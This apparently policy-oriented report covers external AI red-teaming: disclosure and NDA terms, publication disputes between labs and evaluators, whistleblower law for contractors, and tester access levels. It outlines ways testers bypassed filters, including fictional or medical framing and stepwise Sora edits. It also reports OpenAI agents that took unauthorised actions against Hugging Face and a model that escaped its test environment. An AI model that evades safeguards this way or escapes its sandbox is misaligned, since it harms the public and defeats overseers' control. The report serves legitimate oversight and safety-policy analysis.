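Security researchers and companies have argued about publication for decades, and they usually compromise by delaying it until the company has fixed the flaw. Anthropic follows this approach in its May 2026 policy for its security bounty on HackerOne. It says it fully supports researchers' right to disclose the vulnerabilities they find, and asks them to coordinate the timing. However, they must not reveal even that a vulnerability exists until Anthropic gives written confirmation. Anthropic promises to acknowledge reports within three business days, but the policy sets no deadline for that confirmation, so Anthropic decides when researchers can publish.

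Anthropic's policy gives researchers much more freedom to use what they have learned than OpenAI's supplier wording does. Anthropic promises never to restrict researchers from reporting similar vulnerabilities to other organisations. A hacker who finds a weakness in Anthropic's code can check whether a rival has the same one and warn it, whereas an OpenAI supplier who did this would be misusing work product. Anthropic's promise benefits the public, because developers' systems probably share many weaknesses.

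Anthropic promises a safe harbour to researchers who follow its policy, but it alone decides whether they acted in good faith. Researchers must not demand payment as a condition of disclosure or threaten to disclose a flaw irresponsibly. They also give Anthropic full rights to use their reports to fix the flaws, including by sharing details with third parties.

Anthropic's policy does not settle what a red-teamer may publish about its model, Claude. The policy covers flaws in infrastructure and code but excludes jailbreaks and harmful outputs, which Anthropic asks people to report by email. Its invite-only jailbreak bounty may have different terms. The distinction makes some sense, because an engineer can often repair a software flaw completely, after which publishing it does little harm, while a patched jailbreak may return in a slightly different form.

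The platforms' general rules are only defaults. HackerOne's guidelines, which Anthropic tells its researchers to follow, have traditionally allowed publication after the customer closes a report if neither side objects. Bugcrowd's standard terms have traditionally left the decision to the customer. Under its policy for security flaws, which resembles Anthropic's in timing, OpenAI asks people not to publicise details while it is working on a fix and promises in return to treat the report as confidential. That request ends once the flaw is fixed, but OpenAI's statements to network members and bounty hunters include no such end point.

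### Reasons for secrecy and the case against it

The best reason for an NDA is that some findings, such as a working route to a nerve agent, would be dangerous to publish. But this justifies withholding only the dangerous details. The chemist's paper leaves out the prompt and the chemistry, so readers would learn that a safeguard had failed but not how to defeat it.

The contract wording is also poorly suited to dangerous model outputs. A recipe for a weapon is still as harmful after two years, yet the wording for researchers would let them disclose it then unless it was a trade secret. A harmless but commercially useful fact might stay confidential for decades. The drafters seem to have been thinking mainly about competitors. OpenAI may deal with hazardous material in unpublished clauses, and other laws may apply.

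Trade secrets are still a legitimate concern, since competitors would like to know much of what testers see. Ahmad and colleagues observe that intellectual property or legal concerns can make external red teaming impractical, in which case a developer might use its own staff. If testers refused all secrecy, developers would probably show them less. An NDA is partly a condition of access, and a tester may reasonably accept it.

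Developers also worry that testers will gain an advantage from seeing a model early. A researcher could have a paper ready on launch day, or a start-up founder could design a product around a feature that competitors do not know about. A ban on outside use prevents this. Most of that advantage disappears when the model goes on sale, so this concern justifies secrecy only until launch or shortly after.

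Early results can also mislead. Ahmad and colleagues point out that a snapshot without safeguards does not represent the safety of the product customers will use, and that later changes can make findings obsolete. A headline about the chemist's discovery might convince people that ChatGPT gives out recipes for poison when it does not. She could reduce that risk by stating which version she tested. An unreleased model may still be harmful, though, because its developer may use it internally. *OpenAI sets out what safety assessors should test* (Constantin, 2026) reports that OpenAI now wants outside assessors to examine its safety arguments for internal deployment.

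The main objection to approval rights is that a developer could approve favorable reports and block the rest, so that the public sees only good results. METR, Apollo Research and Irregular have all published assessments after OpenAI's review, so OpenAI does not refuse everything. Outsiders can't tell how often it refuses, because an assessor bound by the supplier wording probably could not reveal that OpenAI had rejected a paper. OpenAI also promises that no payment to a third-party assessor depends on the results. That removes the most direct financial pressure, but an assessor who hopes for another contract still has a reason to avoid disputes over what a report says.

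Developers can also influence a report in milder ways than refusal. In August 2026 METR and another AI safety organisation, Redwood Research, published an investigation of OpenAI agents that had taken unauthorised actions against Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. According to Radar Digital's *OpenAI and Anthropic sought control over AI audits* (2026), OpenAI could remove non-public information from the report, and the investigators changed its structure, emphasis, clarity and tone after reading the company's comments. They also said that, apart from exclusions they identified, they had left out nothing relevant to their conclusions. Some of the changes may well have improved the report, and readers at least know about them. A freelancer who could not disclose the terms of her agreement might be unable to tell readers that such changes had been made.

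### The dispute over publication in 2026

By autumn 2026, Anthropic and OpenAI had publicly accepted much of this objection. In September Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, argued that outside assessors should be free to publish their main results "without editorial control". Within days OpenAI endorsed "editorial independence" for them, and on 22 September it released principles for outside assessors. Constantin reported that under these principles developers would get time to fix problems before publication and could request redactions.

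Both companies were less generous in private negotiations. On 13 October, Reuters' *Behind AI industry's call for independent reviews* (2026) reported that they had sought significant control over what evaluators could publish, according to two people familiar with the talks. The talks concerned embedded evaluators, who work inside a developer's offices and see more than an ordinary tester does. The companies feared that these evaluators would take secrets to rivals. Proposals included having the developer's employees watch the evaluators at work and barring anyone embedded at one developer from working at another at the same time. A separate person with knowledge of past dealings told Reuters that judging a model's risk can require information the developer regards as valuable property, which leads to arguments and redactions.

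Stan (2026) reports in *AI labs sought control over what outside evaluators publish, Reuters says* that Anthropic and OpenAI wanted strict control until at least 5 October, and that by 8 October Anthropic's talks with some evaluators seemed to have progressed. Anthropic replied that evaluators it had worked with before choose their own methods and decide what to publish. It reserves the right to check and approve reports by firms new to it while they are still getting to know its models. OpenAI denied that it wanted to approve entire reports, and said that it usually cuts secret details and that evaluators can disclose when the cuts are large.

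The account relies on anonymous sources, but Anthropic confirmed part of it in its reply. Even a temporary right to approve a new firm's report is hard to reconcile with Amodei's phrase. Anthropic's explanation is partly persuasive, because a firm that does not understand a model can publish serious mistakes. But Anthropic could correct those mistakes by commenting on a draft, without the power to stop publication. OpenAI's reply does not match the supplier terms the company published eleven months earlier, which require written approval before any publication. OpenAI may have changed its contracts since, or it may offer embedded evaluators better terms than other suppliers.

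The agreements that followed in November suggest that some evaluators got better terms. *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week project by Transluce, a non-profit research laboratory, starting in early December. Transluce has editorial control of its report, but OpenAI sees it in advance and may request redactions of intellectual property and other non-public information. Transluce may say publicly if the restrictions meaningfully affected its conclusions, and it will publish what access it asked for and what OpenAI declined. Disagreements can go to OpenAI's executives and then to the Safety and Security Committee, an oversight committee of the OpenAI Foundation's board. The committee will also receive the unredacted findings.

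Apollo Research, which is sending six people to OpenAI for four months, obtained a protection that the 2025 supplier wording lacks. OpenAI may request redactions of confidential information, including evidence behind a conclusion, but not simply because a finding is unfavourable, according to Apollo's announcement, quoted in Mowshowitz (2026), *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*. Apollo may publish information based on conversations with employees only if OpenAI formally attests to it or Apollo can establish it independently, but it may reveal that OpenAI declined to attest. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) calls the right to explain the conditions and limits of its work "meta-transparency" and describes OpenAI's agreement to it as essential.

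Even so, these terms would not let the chemist publish her original paper, because Transluce cannot publish results about internal-only models. If she worked there and found her flaw in a snapshot used only inside the company, the board committee would read about it but the public would not. Transluce has expert staff, a public profile and the option of walking away, yet it did not obtain the right to publish such a finding, so a freelancer probably could not either.

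### What an individual can expect

No public account describes an individual red-teamer negotiating a confidentiality clause with a developer, so any conclusion about freelancers is an inference. They do seem to have less bargaining power than an organisation like Apollo. If Apollo had refused OpenAI's terms, OpenAI would have lost one of the few organisations able to do the work and might have faced awkward questions about why. A developer can replace one tester out of fifty with somebody else on its list, and nobody outside will notice. The biology bounty's announcement presents the NDA as a condition of entry, and an entrant who might win nothing has little reason to hire a lawyer to contest it.

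Measures designed for organisations can also be harder on an individual. If a developer bars an evaluator from working at a rival at the same time, the evaluator's employer can send a colleague to the rival, but a freelancer has to turn the job down. Cool-off periods raise a similar problem. OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* lists them among its protocols, along with conflict disclosures, and they presumably require a gap before an assessor takes certain other work. An organisation can pay an employee's salary during that gap, while a freelancer would have to be paid by the developer or live on savings.

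A red-teamer who gets the chance to negotiate could ask for terms that organisations have already won. The easiest for a developer to grant would be permission to state publicly that she tested the model, under what conditions, and whether the company removed anything from her account, since none of that reveals a jailbreak or a trade secret. She could also ask for an answer to any publication request within a fixed number of days, and for freedom to publish non-hazardous results about released models, which OpenAI's researcher wording already appears to allow. For a snapshot that is never released, she could ask for the term Transluce obtained, delivery of the full finding to a board committee that does not report to the team whose model she tested.

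## What the law lets a bound contractor disclose

Some laws let people report certain matters to officials even if they have signed an NDA that forbids it, and others penalise companies that retaliate. Many of these laws protect employees but not freelancers, so a red-teamer first has to check whether each one covers freelancers. Several of the protections also apply only to reports of lawbreaking, and a developer may not have broken any law even if its model does something as alarming as helping plan the synthesis of a poison.

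| Law | Status in December 2026 | Independent contractors | What a person may report |
|---|---|---|---|
| Defend Trade Secrets Act (US) | In force since May 2016 | Covered | Suspected violations of any law |
| SEC Rule 21F-17 (US) | In force | Covered as "individuals" | Possible securities violations |
| SB 53 (California) | In force since January 2026 | Probably not covered | Catastrophic risks and violations of the act |
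| Labor Law section 740 (New York) | In force | Covered unless they are employers themselves | Violations of law and specific dangers to public health or safety |
| RAISE Act (New York) | Signed; takes effect on 1 January 2027 | No whistleblower protection for anyone | Critical safety incidents |
| AI Whistleblower Protection Act (US) | A bill, still before Congress in August 2026 | Would be covered | AI-related violations and dangers |
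| Whistleblower Directive (EU) | In force; extended to the AI Act on 2 August 2026 | Covered | Breaches of listed EU laws |

### Federal protections already in force

The Defend Trade Secrets Act of 2016 added an immunity to trade-secret law. Under the relevant chapter of the US Code, GovInfo's *Economic espionage*, a person may disclose a trade secret in confidence to a federal, state or local official, or to a lawyer, solely to report or investigate a suspected violation of law. She may also include it in a court filing made under seal. Neither the company nor a prosecutor can use trade-secret law against her for these disclosures.

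Employers must mention this immunity in any contract that governs confidential information, and for this purpose contractors and consultants count as employees. A company that omits the notice can still sue over a trade secret, but it can't recover its legal fees or the extra damages that punish deliberate theft. A tester can look in her agreement for the notice or a reference to a policy on reporting violations, but she has the immunity even if the agreement contains neither.

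The act's immunity covers only trade-secret law, so it doesn't expressly stop a developer from suing a freelancer for breach of contract if she violates an NDA. Judges sometimes refuse to enforce a contract against someone who reported wrongdoing to the authorities, but the freelancer would have to pay a lawyer to make that argument. The immunity also doesn't oblige the developer to hire her again.

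Under Rule 21F-17 of the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC), which regulates American financial markets, nobody may impede an individual from communicating directly with SEC staff about a possible securities violation. Threatening to enforce a confidentiality agreement, such as an NDA, counts as impeding, according to eCFR's *Staff communications with individuals reporting possible securities law violations*. In a case against Collector's Coffee, an online auction platform for sports memorabilia, a court held that the rule protects investors as well as employees, according to National Law Review. The rule should therefore protect freelancers too.

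The rule might not cover what she found, because a chatbot's dangerous answer isn't a securities violation, although a developer might have committed one if it told investors it had fixed the flaw when it knew it hadn't. The rule also protects only conversations with the SEC, so she couldn't rely on it to warn a health agency or a newspaper.

### California and New York

California's SB 53 applies to developers that have trained a model with more than 10²⁶ calculations. Under AGORA's *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025), such a developer may not use a contract to stop a "covered employee" from reporting a specific and substantial danger resulting from a catastrophic risk. The employee may report it to the state attorney general, a federal authority or certain people inside the company. A catastrophic risk is one that could kill or seriously injure more than 50 people, or cause over $1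 billion in damage, in a single incident of a listed kind. One listed kind is expert-level help with a biological or chemical weapon, which many red-teamers look for.

Public.Law's *Labor Code section 1107* defines a covered employee as "an employee responsible for assessing, managing, or addressing risk of critical safety incidents". A red-teamer's work fits most of that definition, but a freelancer is probably not an "employee". LawAI's *Whistleblower Protections in SB 53* concludes that neither SB 53 nor California's general whistleblower statute covers contractors, and gives red-teaming as an example of safety work that developers often contract out. LawAI acknowledges that a contractor who works full-time for one company on a long contract might persuade a court that she is an employee.

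Even a part-time tester may be able to argue that she is an employee, because California's Labor Code presumes that a paid worker is one unless the company proves otherwise. Among other things, the company must show that the work falls outside its usual business, which could be hard for an AI developer when the work is testing AI models. But the code exempts many professional services and dealings between businesses, and a person who works five hours a year from her own office doesn't look much like an employee. She would be unwise to break an NDA on this argument alone.

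SB 53 helps contractors more through the duties it places on developers. A large developer (one with annual revenue above $500 million) must publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and must not make materially false statements about those risks. If it has promised in its framework to fix serious red-team findings before release, and then ignores one, it may have broken the law. The tester then has a suspected violation to report, which is a condition of the federal trade-secret immunity.

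The act also requires the state's Office of Emergency Services to take reports of critical safety incidents from any member of the public. This is of limited use because most such incidents involve harm that has already happened, and the main exception, a model that deceives its developer to escape monitoring, doesn't count if a test was designed to provoke the deception. The office must review developers' reports but "may" review the public's. The act doesn't release members of the public from NDAs.

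New York is setting up a similar reporting system. The governor signed the Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act in December 2025 and an amended version on 27 March 2026, according to the law firm Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). An early version of the bill would have penalized retaliation against employees, according to Whistleblower Network News' *New York's Proposed RAISE Act Includes Employee Protections for AI Whistleblowers*. But the amended text, in the New York State Senate's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*, has no whistleblower section.

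A New York freelancer has better protection under an older law that doesn't mention AI. Section 740 of the state's Labor Law (New York State Senate, *Retaliatory action by employers; prohibition*) counts independent contractors as employees if they carry out work for the employer's business and are not employers themselves. It protects contractors who report suspected lawbreaking or a "substantial and specific danger to the public health or safety", and it has no 50-person threshold. A freelancer must usually alert a supervisor and allow a reasonable time to fix the problem before going to a public body. She can skip this step if the danger is imminent and serious, or if she reasonably believes the supervisor already knows and won't act.

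If the company punishes her, she has two years to sue for lost pay and other remedies, including punitive damages if the retaliation was wilful. If her suit is baseless, she could have to pay the company's legal costs. Whether the company suing her over her NDA would count as retaliation is less certain, because the section's examples mostly concern jobs and immigration status. Still, on paper this is the strongest American law for an outside red-teamer, provided New York law governs her work.

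### The bills in Congress

The AI Whistleblower Protection Act, which Senator Chuck Grassley introduced in May 2025, would give contractors across the country similar rights. In June 2026 he and Senator Chris Coons proposed nearly the same protections as an amendment to the annual defence bill. The original text already lists current and former independent contractors (Senator Grassley's office, *AI Whistleblower Protection Act*), although *Congress Can Get AI Whistleblower Protection Right On Its First Try* (Sayidali, Ganz and Koch, 2026) credits the defence version with extending protection to contractors.

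The bill's main advantage is that it would let people report a substantial and specific danger without identifying a law that had been broken. Sayidali and colleagues illustrate the gap in current law with an OpenAI model that escaped its test environment and reached Hugging Face's systems. It is unclear whether current law would have protected an employee who had warned the government beforehand.

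The bill could still leave unpaid testers unprotected. The text published by the U.S. Congress defines an employer as anyone who pays "any compensation" to a covered individual in exchange for work, so a tester who declines payment, or a bounty hunter who wins nothing, may have no employer to hold responsible. For paid testers, the bill would forbid blacklisting and any discrimination in the terms of their contract work. AIWI, a non-profit that supports AI whistleblowers, wants Congress to add a ban on NDAs that impede reports, modelled on the SEC's rule, and protection for people who go public when other channels fail.

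A separate bill, the Great American AI Act, would freeze state laws on AI development for three years, as Tech Times' *Federal AI Regulation Bill Freezes State Consumer Protections for Three Years* (2026) reported in June. The bill includes its own whistleblower protections, but it could weaken SB 53, which does not apply where federal law overrides it. The freeze seems less likely to cover New York's section 740, which is a general employment law.

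### The European directive

The EU's Whistleblower Directive of 2019 protects anyone who learns of a breach through work, including the self-employed. A company may not retaliate by cancelling a freelancer's contract or blacklisting her in the industry. Even if she has signed an NDA, she is not liable for breaking confidentiality if she had reasonable grounds to believe that the disclosure was necessary to reveal the breach, and she cannot waive any of these rights by contract.

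Article 87 of the AI Act applies the EU's whistleblower directive to reports of infringements of the act. Developers of the most capable general-purpose models must test them adversarially, reduce serious risks and report serious incidents, so ignoring a red-teamer's warning could be an infringement. She may report it straight to an authority, and may go public if the authority takes no appropriate action within three months, or six in justified cases. If she reasonably believes that the public faces imminent danger, she may go public at once.

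The protection depends on national law, because each member state had to write the directive into its own statutes. Germany did so in 2023 with a law that covers most crimes and a list of other breaches. A lawyer for a German tester would need to check whether the tester's finding falls under the AI Act or a listed subject such as product safety.

### Talking about pay

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees in the United States when they discuss pay with one another, even if their contract forbids it. Congress excluded independent contractors from the Act in 1947, after the Supreme Court treated newspaper sellers as employees. The idea was that contractors run their own businesses and set their own prices, so they don't need the rights of workers who bargain together.

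The act would generally not cover the independent contractors in Mercor's listing for safety red-teamers, but testers employed by a staffing company could usually compare wages freely. A contractor may discuss pay if her agreement allows it, but OpenAI's supplier wording makes the agreement's terms confidential. She could argue that the company controls her work so closely that she is really an employee, but that would be a slow process.

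### Safe harbours and the case for wider ones

People who test without an invitation may have no NDA to break, but a company could accuse them of hacking or of violating its terms of service. Under a typical safe harbour clause in a bounty policy, the company treats testing within the rules as authorised, which removes the main basis for a hacking claim, and promises not to sue. The clause can't bind prosecutors or other companies whose systems the tester touches, and it doesn't release testers from NDAs they have signed separately.

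For red-teamers, the larger omission from a safe harbour is often the model's own behaviour. Anthropic's security bounty excludes jailbreaks, so somebody who gets Claude to describe a weapon can't assume that the bounty's safe harbour applies. *A Safe Harbor for AI Evaluation and Red Teaming* (Longpre, Kapoor and colleagues, 2024) proposes that developers promise not to sue good-faith researchers who study such behaviour or suspend their accounts. A suspension can end a project even without a lawsuit. The paper suggests that universities or other trusted bodies could approve researchers in advance, or that researchers could appeal against suspensions.

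*In-House Evaluation Is Not Enough* (Longpre, Klyman and colleagues, 2025) adds a plan for what happens after someone finds a flaw. Researchers would report flaws in a standard format, developers would run disclosure programmes that cover flaws in a model's behaviour, and a shared centre would pass each report to every company the flaw might affect. A jailbreak that works on one developer's model often works on another's, so telling only the first company leaves the others exposed.

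Developers have reasonable objections. Someone seeking a weapon can pose as a researcher and may type identical requests, so a promise never to suspend researchers' accounts could let a dangerous user keep access. Approving researchers in advance would help but would bring back the problems of vetting. A shared centre would hold working jailbreaks that a thief would want, and Bugcrowd found that open programmes attract bad reports. These are good reasons to check identities and restrict who sees the details, but weaker reasons to let a developer alone decide who acted in good faith, since it has a stake in the answer whenever a finding embarrasses it.

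### Two freelancers with the same finding

Suppose two freelancers, one in California and one in Germany, are doing paid work under NDAs when each finds that a model gives expert-level help with a biological weapon. Both report it to the developer, which had promised in its published framework to fix such flaws before release. The developer releases the model unchanged in both places and stops answering their emails.

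| Whom she tells | Freelancer in California | Freelancer in Germany |
|---|---|---|
| The developer's managers | Probably allowed by the NDA; little protection if they drop her, unless she counts as an employee | Protected if the developer opens its reporting channel to contractors |
| Her own lawyer | Trade-secret immunity if the purpose is to report a suspected violation | The lawyer must keep her confidence |
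| The authorities | Trade-secret immunity for a confidential report to the state attorney general; a contract claim and lost work remain possible | Protection from liability and retaliation if she reports to Germany's Federal Office of Justice or the EU's AI Office |
| The SEC | The developer may not impede a report that it misled investors | The same rule should apply |
| A journalist | No clear protection | Protected if the authorities fail to act in time or the danger is imminent |
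| A rival developer | No clear protection | No clear protection |

The Californian should see a lawyer first and then report confidentially to the attorney general. Her report should describe the broken promise as well as the dangerous answer, because she may not be reporting a violation of law if she describes only the danger. She could also approach a board member, as Nathan Labenz did about GPT-4, but none of these laws clearly protects a contractor who does that.

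The German tester can go directly to the authorities, and she has a good defence if the developer sues her in Germany. But her contract might send disputes to a Californian court, where a judge might not apply German law. She should also disclose no more than the report requires, leaving out other testers' names and unrelated product plans.

Both would be worse off if the developer had abandoned the model instead of releasing it. The Californian could no longer point to the broken promise about release. The AI Act generally excludes research and testing before a model goes on the market, so the German's finding might not concern an infringement. The directive would still protect her if she had reasonable grounds to believe that her finding did concern one.

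## What developers' reports say about access in each campaign

How much a tester could leak, publish or report to a regulator depends on what the developer let her see. Most of the evidence about access comes from developers, in system cards and in Ahmad and colleagues' 2024 paper on OpenAI's campaigns. These documents are good sources on what kinds of access exist and why, but they are less reliable on how much testing took place, because the developer decides which figures to print.

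### The steps of a campaign

A campaign begins with guesses about what could go wrong. OpenAI's staff make the first guesses because they have seen early test results and know where the new model is likely to be stronger than the last. They also consider how people will use the product and which kinds of content have caused trouble before. Ahmad and colleagues recommend specifying, for each guess, the harm, the likely victim and who or what would cause it. In the natural sciences, for example, testers might ask whether the model makes dangerous work faster or cheaper, or lets someone with less training do it.

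Developers decide whom to hire based on these guesses. For GPT-4, OpenAI prioritized the natural sciences, cybersecurity and the danger of a model acting on its own to gain power. For the image generator DALL-E 3, it was more concerned about misleading pictures and biased portrayals, so it needed people with different experience.

Staff then choose a model version and an interface, and write the instructions. In an exploratory campaign, testers look wherever they like. In a structured one, the developer assigns subjects, describes the attackers testers should imagine and specifies how to present the results. Open-ended instructions can produce findings that are hard to compare, while structured ones produce tidier data but reveal more about what worries the company.

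The last step is to build tests from what people found. Testers exploring DALL-E 3 discovered weak spots in its handling of misinformation, sexual content and self-harm. OpenAI had GPT-4 write many variations on their prompts. It then used a separate GPT-4 classifier to check whether the language model passing requests to DALL-E 3 refused each bad prompt or reworded it to make it safe. Testers of GPT-4 noticed that it could read and write Base64, a way of encoding data as ordinary characters. OpenAI then tested whether one model could encrypt or compress a message that another could decode.

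### Four levels of access

Ahmad and colleagues describe four versions of a model that a developer might give to testers. They compare what the developer would learn from each version but not how much damage a leak would do, so readers have to infer that from how each version behaves.

The earliest version of a model that red-teamers test is a snapshot without safeguards. Testing it shows what the model can do before developers train it to refuse requests, which helps staff plan the rest of its training. But such snapshots are awkward to use and may understate the finished model's capabilities. Engineers may also have to build one specially. If a tester shared her login, strangers could use a clumsy model that has no safeguards. If she only talked about it, she would reveal that a new model existed and roughly how good it was.

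A later version may have partial safeguards, typically trained refusals without the separate filters that will surround the finished product, so testers can attack the refusals on their own. This proved useful in autumn 2026, when SecureBio, a non-profit that studies catastrophic biological risks, tested OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra. One of its benchmarks consists of requests for help getting a dangerous DNA order past manufacturers' screening. According to SecureBio's *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the first version it received with the biological filters off refused only 2.1% of these requests, whereas earlier pre-release models had refused all of them. In some cases the model swapped the dangerous sequence for a harmless one and kept helping, although the same advice might have worked for the dangerous one.

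After SecureBio reported the problem, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with full safeguards had already been blocking every request, so a tester who saw only those would have missed the fault. The fault still mattered because an attacker might get past the filters with a jailbreak, and OpenAI can turn the filters off for approved customers. If information leaked from this level of access, people could learn how to defeat the refusals, and the same method might work on the released model whenever the filters failed.

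Testers may instead get an unreleased model with both its refusals and its filters in place. This is close to what customers will use, though it may lack the account bans and investigations that follow misuse. A leaked jailbreak for this version would be more serious than one for an earlier version, because it would defeat the defences the developer was about to launch with, perhaps within days.

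Finally, testers can attack the released product, with all its safeguards and enforcement in place. OpenAI's biology bounties have mostly worked this way, and the April 2026 edition was limited to one model in one app. But the public already has the model when the findings arrive. A leak would reveal almost nothing about the model, but anyone with an account could try a leaked jailbreak the same day. As a model nears release, testers have fewer secrets about it to give away, but any jailbreak they find becomes more useful to an attacker.

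### The interface

The interface also affects what testers can find. An API, which lets a program send requests to the model, suits testers who can write code and want to try hundreds of variations, while the product itself suits those who want to behave like ordinary customers. OpenAI has also used special feedback platforms, which can show several replies to the same prompt side by side and ask the tester fixed questions about them. Ahmad and colleagues note that a ChatGPT-like screen encourages people to explore, while a screen designed for labelling data steers them into narrow tasks.

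An expert in child safety who cannot program would get little from an API, while a programmer might find the product frustratingly slow. Developers can offer both, but they then have more access to secure. Anyone with a leaked API key could send thousands of automated requests unless the developer had capped the number. A feedback platform gives the developer more control over what testers see and makes their findings easier to collect.

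For GPT-6 Astra, released in September 2026, OpenAI gave outside jailbreak testers what it calls "grey-box" access, meaning a partial view of how the system works. According to OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), a testing API showed them the stage at which the safeguards had blocked an attack. Testers could therefore concentrate on the layer that stopped them, whereas a customer who gets a refusal may not know whether it came from the model or a filter. As with GPT-5.6, this information would also help an attacker.

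### Models that answer every request

OpenAI by default gives outside assessors models intended for the public, and more sensitive access when a test requires it. The experts who tested their own biological scenarios on ChatGPT Agent and GPT-5 needed helpful-only versions. With an ordinary model, they could not always have told whether a poor answer was due to limited knowledge or safety training.

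The experts gave their judgements through surveys. OpenAI wanted to know whether the model could bring a motivated novice much closer to doing the work competently, so the experts noted where it gave detailed help with a step and where it gave only a summary. Experts can judge well whether the advice is correct, but they are less able to judge how a novice would cope, because a virologist may not notice which unwritten skills she is using to fill the gaps. An experiment with novices would test this more directly, though it would be slower and raise its own safety problems.

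Removing a model's refusals does not necessarily make it more capable. In a test of predicting how mutations change a human protein, GPT-6 Astra scored 0.40 and a helpful-only version scored 0.35, where 1 would be a perfect prediction. In another test, on how well bat coronaviruses enter cells, the helpful-only version did slightly better, scoring 0.45 against 0.42. OpenAI reports that both results fell below the levels that would have concerned it most. A helpful-only model is dangerous mainly because it does not refuse requests, so a stranger who obtained a login would not need a jailbreak. Anthropic judged in June 2026 that its Mythos 5 model, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers.

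Experts are also needed to interpret the scores. When SecureBio tested a helpful-only version of GPT-6 Astra on its DNA-screening task, it saw for the first time an answer that earned full marks on both criteria. But SecureBio's specialists who reviewed the answer doubted its efficiency and reliability, and could not say whether the method would work in practice. A press report that gave only the score would have been alarming and possibly wrong.

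### The Sora campaign

OpenAI's testing of its video generator Sora is one of the better documented campaigns. In early 2024, OpenAI had people test a version without production safeguards. From September to December, outside testers in nine countries used the actual product while staff were still building its safeguards. The *Sora System Card* (2024) reports that they tested more than 15,000 generations, or roughly 150 to 200 a day for the whole group. OpenAI released Sora on 9 December, so the testing continued almost until launch.

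Testers found they could weaken the filters on sexual content by using medical, science fiction or fantasy scenarios. They also tried metaphors and suggestive wording, and learned over many attempts which words triggered a refusal. OpenAI added defences in response.

The testers' more elaborate method used Sora's editing tools. They would generate many videos, choose the most worrying one and use it as the starting point for another, moving step by step towards something that no single prompt could produce. They could also upload an innocent picture and edit it into a violent or sexual video. Testers limited to text prompts would not have found either route. OpenAI tightened its filters on prompts, uploads and finished videos, and added testers' prompts to its automated tests. It also lists feedback from red-teamers among the data used to train Sora.

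OpenAI does not give the number of testers. The 15,000 generations could have come from ten people testing heavily or a hundred testing occasionally, and the two groups would probably notice different things. The testers came from nine countries, far fewer than in OpenAI's separate programme for artists, in which more than 300 people from over 60 countries made more than 500,000 requests in nine months. The artists were there to give creative feedback, but they also had early access, and members of this wider group opened Sora to the public in November 2024.

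### Campaigns in 2026 and their missing numbers

Four private organisations did the outside jailbreak testing of GPT-6 Astra that OpenAI describes most fully. They combined human testers with automated methods and sent OpenAI complete records of their attacks so that staff could reproduce them. OpenAI first checked whether each jailbreak unlocked help that its policies forbid, and then whether the model remained competent while giving it. The second check matters because some jailbreaks impair a model so badly that its answers are useless. For cybersecurity, OpenAI measured competence with ExploitBench, a set of tasks in which the model tries to exploit known flaws in browser software.

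None of the four organisations found a jailbreak that met these criteria, though they may have found weaker ones. OpenAI's own searches uncovered new jailbreaks that got the model to help develop exploits, and the company then worked to block those jailbreaks. Its staff had the advantage of being able to read the model's reasoning and the internal safeguard rules. One part of their automated testing also used the equivalent of about 200,000 hours on an A100, a common AI chip. The difference in results could therefore come from access, effort or the standard for counting a success, and the card does not give enough detail to separate these explanations.

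SC Media's *Mythos-level Fable model released to public* gives Anthropic's figures for a public bounty on Claude Fable 5, which the company released in June 2026. Entrants made about 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours. That averages one attempt every 36 seconds, so many entrants probably used scripts. They found no universal jailbreak and only two that worked on particular tasks. Testers also had to deal with an unusual safeguard. When Anthropic's filters detect a cybersecurity request, the older Claude Opus 4.8 answers instead, so a tester who gets a harmful reply needs to know which model wrote it.

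| Campaign | Outside testers | What they could use | Time or volume | Reported result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4, 2022 to 2023 | More than 50 experts | Versions before release | 10 to 40 hours each, over several months | Dangerous chemistry, bias and invented facts |
| Sora, 2024 | People in nine countries; number not given | The product, with changing safeguards | September to December; over 15,000 generations | Ways round the filters, through prompts, uploads and editing tools |
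| Claude Fable 5 bounty, 2026 | Members of the public | The model with its safeguards | About 100,000 attempts in an estimated 1,000 hours | No universal jailbreak; two for particular tasks |
| GPT-6 Astra jailbreak testing, 2026 | Four private organisations; headcount not given | Testing API with feedback on blocked attacks | No dates or hours in the system card | No jailbreak met OpenAI's criteria |
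| GPT-6 Astra biology testing, 2026 | SecureBio | Pre-release and helpful-only versions, and two with safeguards | No dates or hours in the system card | Refused 82.9% of harmful requests, up from 66.2% for GPT-5.6 Sol |
| GPT-6.2 Astra biology testing, 2026 | SecureBio | One model with its filters off, with no biological safeguards, and with full safeguards | 18 days from first access to final report | Missing refusals, which OpenAI then fixed |

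The gaps in the table are easier to judge against OpenAI's own suggestions for what a developer might disclose about a campaign. Ahmad and colleagues list several items, including which versions people tested and when, the testers' backgrounds, and examples that influenced decisions. The Sora card includes dates, subjects and useful examples, but little about who the testers were. The GPT-6 Astra card explains how OpenAI judged jailbreaks, but its account of the four organisations' work has no dates, testers' backgrounds or sample attacks.

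OpenAI has a good reason to leave out some of this, because the safeguards chapter is a public summary of an internal report that contains details an attacker could use, and a sample jailbreak might be one of them. That reason doesn't apply to the number of testers or the hours they worked. OpenAI gave numbers for other outside experts it consulted for the same card. It surveyed 14 when setting the thresholds for its new biology tests and invited 25 scientists and biosecurity specialists to a two-day workshop. Knowing how many people attacked the safeguards, and for how long, would help readers judge what their failure to find a serious jailbreak shows. Fifty people failing for a month would be fairly strong evidence of safety, much stronger than two people failing for an afternoon.

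The cards also omit how many people OpenAI turned away, whether it ended anyone's access early, and how often it disagreed with a tester who considered a finding serious. Ahmad and colleagues acknowledge that testers and developers can differ about what behaviour is acceptable. A tester's warning may not appear in the card if the company rejected it.

### How long testers get

In April 2025 the Financial Times reported that OpenAI had given testers only days to examine its o3 model, compared with six months for GPT-4. People involved said testing had become less thorough and lacked resources. The Decoder's summary of the report, *Security testing under pressure as OpenAI accelerates AI development*, adds that OpenAI was trying to keep pace with Meta, Google and xAI.

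OpenAI replied that automation had made its testing more efficient. Johannes Heidecke, who led its safety systems, said the company had found a good balance between speed and thoroughness. A former technical employee also complained that OpenAI was testing intermediate versions of its models and then releasing different ones. OpenAI answered that those versions were nearly identical to the final models.

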